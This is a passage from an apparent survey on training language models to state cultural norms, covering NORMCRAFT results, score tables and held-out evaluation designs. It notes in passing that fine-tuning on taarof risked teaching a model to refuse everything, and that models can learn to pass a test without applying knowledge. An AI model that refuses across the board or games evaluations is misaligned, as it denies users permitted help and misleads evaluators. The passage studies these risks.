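Training on paired scenarios might fix the weaknesses they reveal, and *NORMCRAFT* (November 2026) comes close to such training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read a scene and state the norm behind it. The expected answer is the same whether the character follows the norm, breaks it or hasn't acted yet, so the model has to separate the character's behavior from the norm. A second model, which gets no extra training, then receives the stated norm in its prompt and answers the user.

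The next table shows how closely the stated norms matched the reference norms, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna did the scoring.

| Test set | No training | Three examples in the prompt | Trained on 1,290 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New norms, same construction method | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| SafeWorld | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| CultureBank | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| *Moral Stories* | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

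Training beat the three examples most clearly on scenes the researchers built in the same way as the training data. Its advantage was much smaller on two outside sets of cultural questions, and it did slightly worse than the examples on *Moral Stories*. We would expect this if the model had partly learned the style of the scenes.

The effect on the final answers was also modest. On SafeWorld, the share of answers that mentioned the reference norm rose from 52% to 77% with the trained model's help, but it rose to 73% with help from the same model without training. When two people scored answers to 50 of the questions, the three-example version averaged 75% and the trained version 73%, well within the margin of error.

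Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the answering model itself to imitate written answers to the same scenes. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social knowledge fell from 94.0% to 83.5%, mainly because it had learned the form of its training examples and no longer answered in the required format.

The training set also has no scenes in which the right response is that no custom applies, because all 1,290 examples require at least one norm. The model might well state the gift custom for Jun's parcel of spare parts.

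#### What to hold out

The *NORMCRAFT* test set contains new norms, but from countries that also appear in training, and models from one family wrote both sets. Some of the new norms may also closely resemble old ones. Ruling out more of the alternative explanations would take several kinds of held-out data:

| Held out from training | Example | What success would make less likely |
|---|---|---|
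| Norms | Train on presents in China and test on leftovers in China. | The model memorised answers about particular customs. |
| Cultures | Leave out every pair set in Egypt and test on those. | The model learned which answers go with a country's name. |
| Edit types | Train on changes of action and test on changes of circumstance. | The model learned which actions are usually wrong. |
| Writers | Train on pairs that a model wrote and test on pairs that people wrote. | The model learned one writer's habits. |
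| Answer formats | Train on yes/no judgments and test on advice. | The model learned how to fill in one kind of test. |

Holding out edit types is especially important for matched pairs. If every training pair about presents contrasts opening with waiting, a model can learn that opening is always wrong. It would then pass new pairs of the same type but fail when a parcel contains a spare part instead of a present. Fine-tuning on taarof carried a similar risk of teaching a model to refuse everything.

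Improvement in a new format is stronger evidence than improvement in the format used for training. Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 27,860 of their simulated conversations also improved results on outside multiple-choice tests about culture and on safety classification. They selected high-quality conversations for the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that any cultural dialogue would have the same effect.

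Success on held-out norms needs careful interpretation because customs are partly arbitrary. Training on how presents are given in China can't teach a model what an Egyptian host thinks of a guest who clears their plate. If that training improves the model's answers about the plate, the model has either become better at using information it had already learned or picked up a cue to the expected answer.

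To investigate this, a designer can ask the model directly about each held-out norm before training, using a true statement and its negation, as *CultureForest* does. If the model has learned to apply its knowledge, most of the improvement should be on norms that it got right beforehand. An equally large improvement on norms that it got wrong would suggest that it had learned how to pass the test instead.
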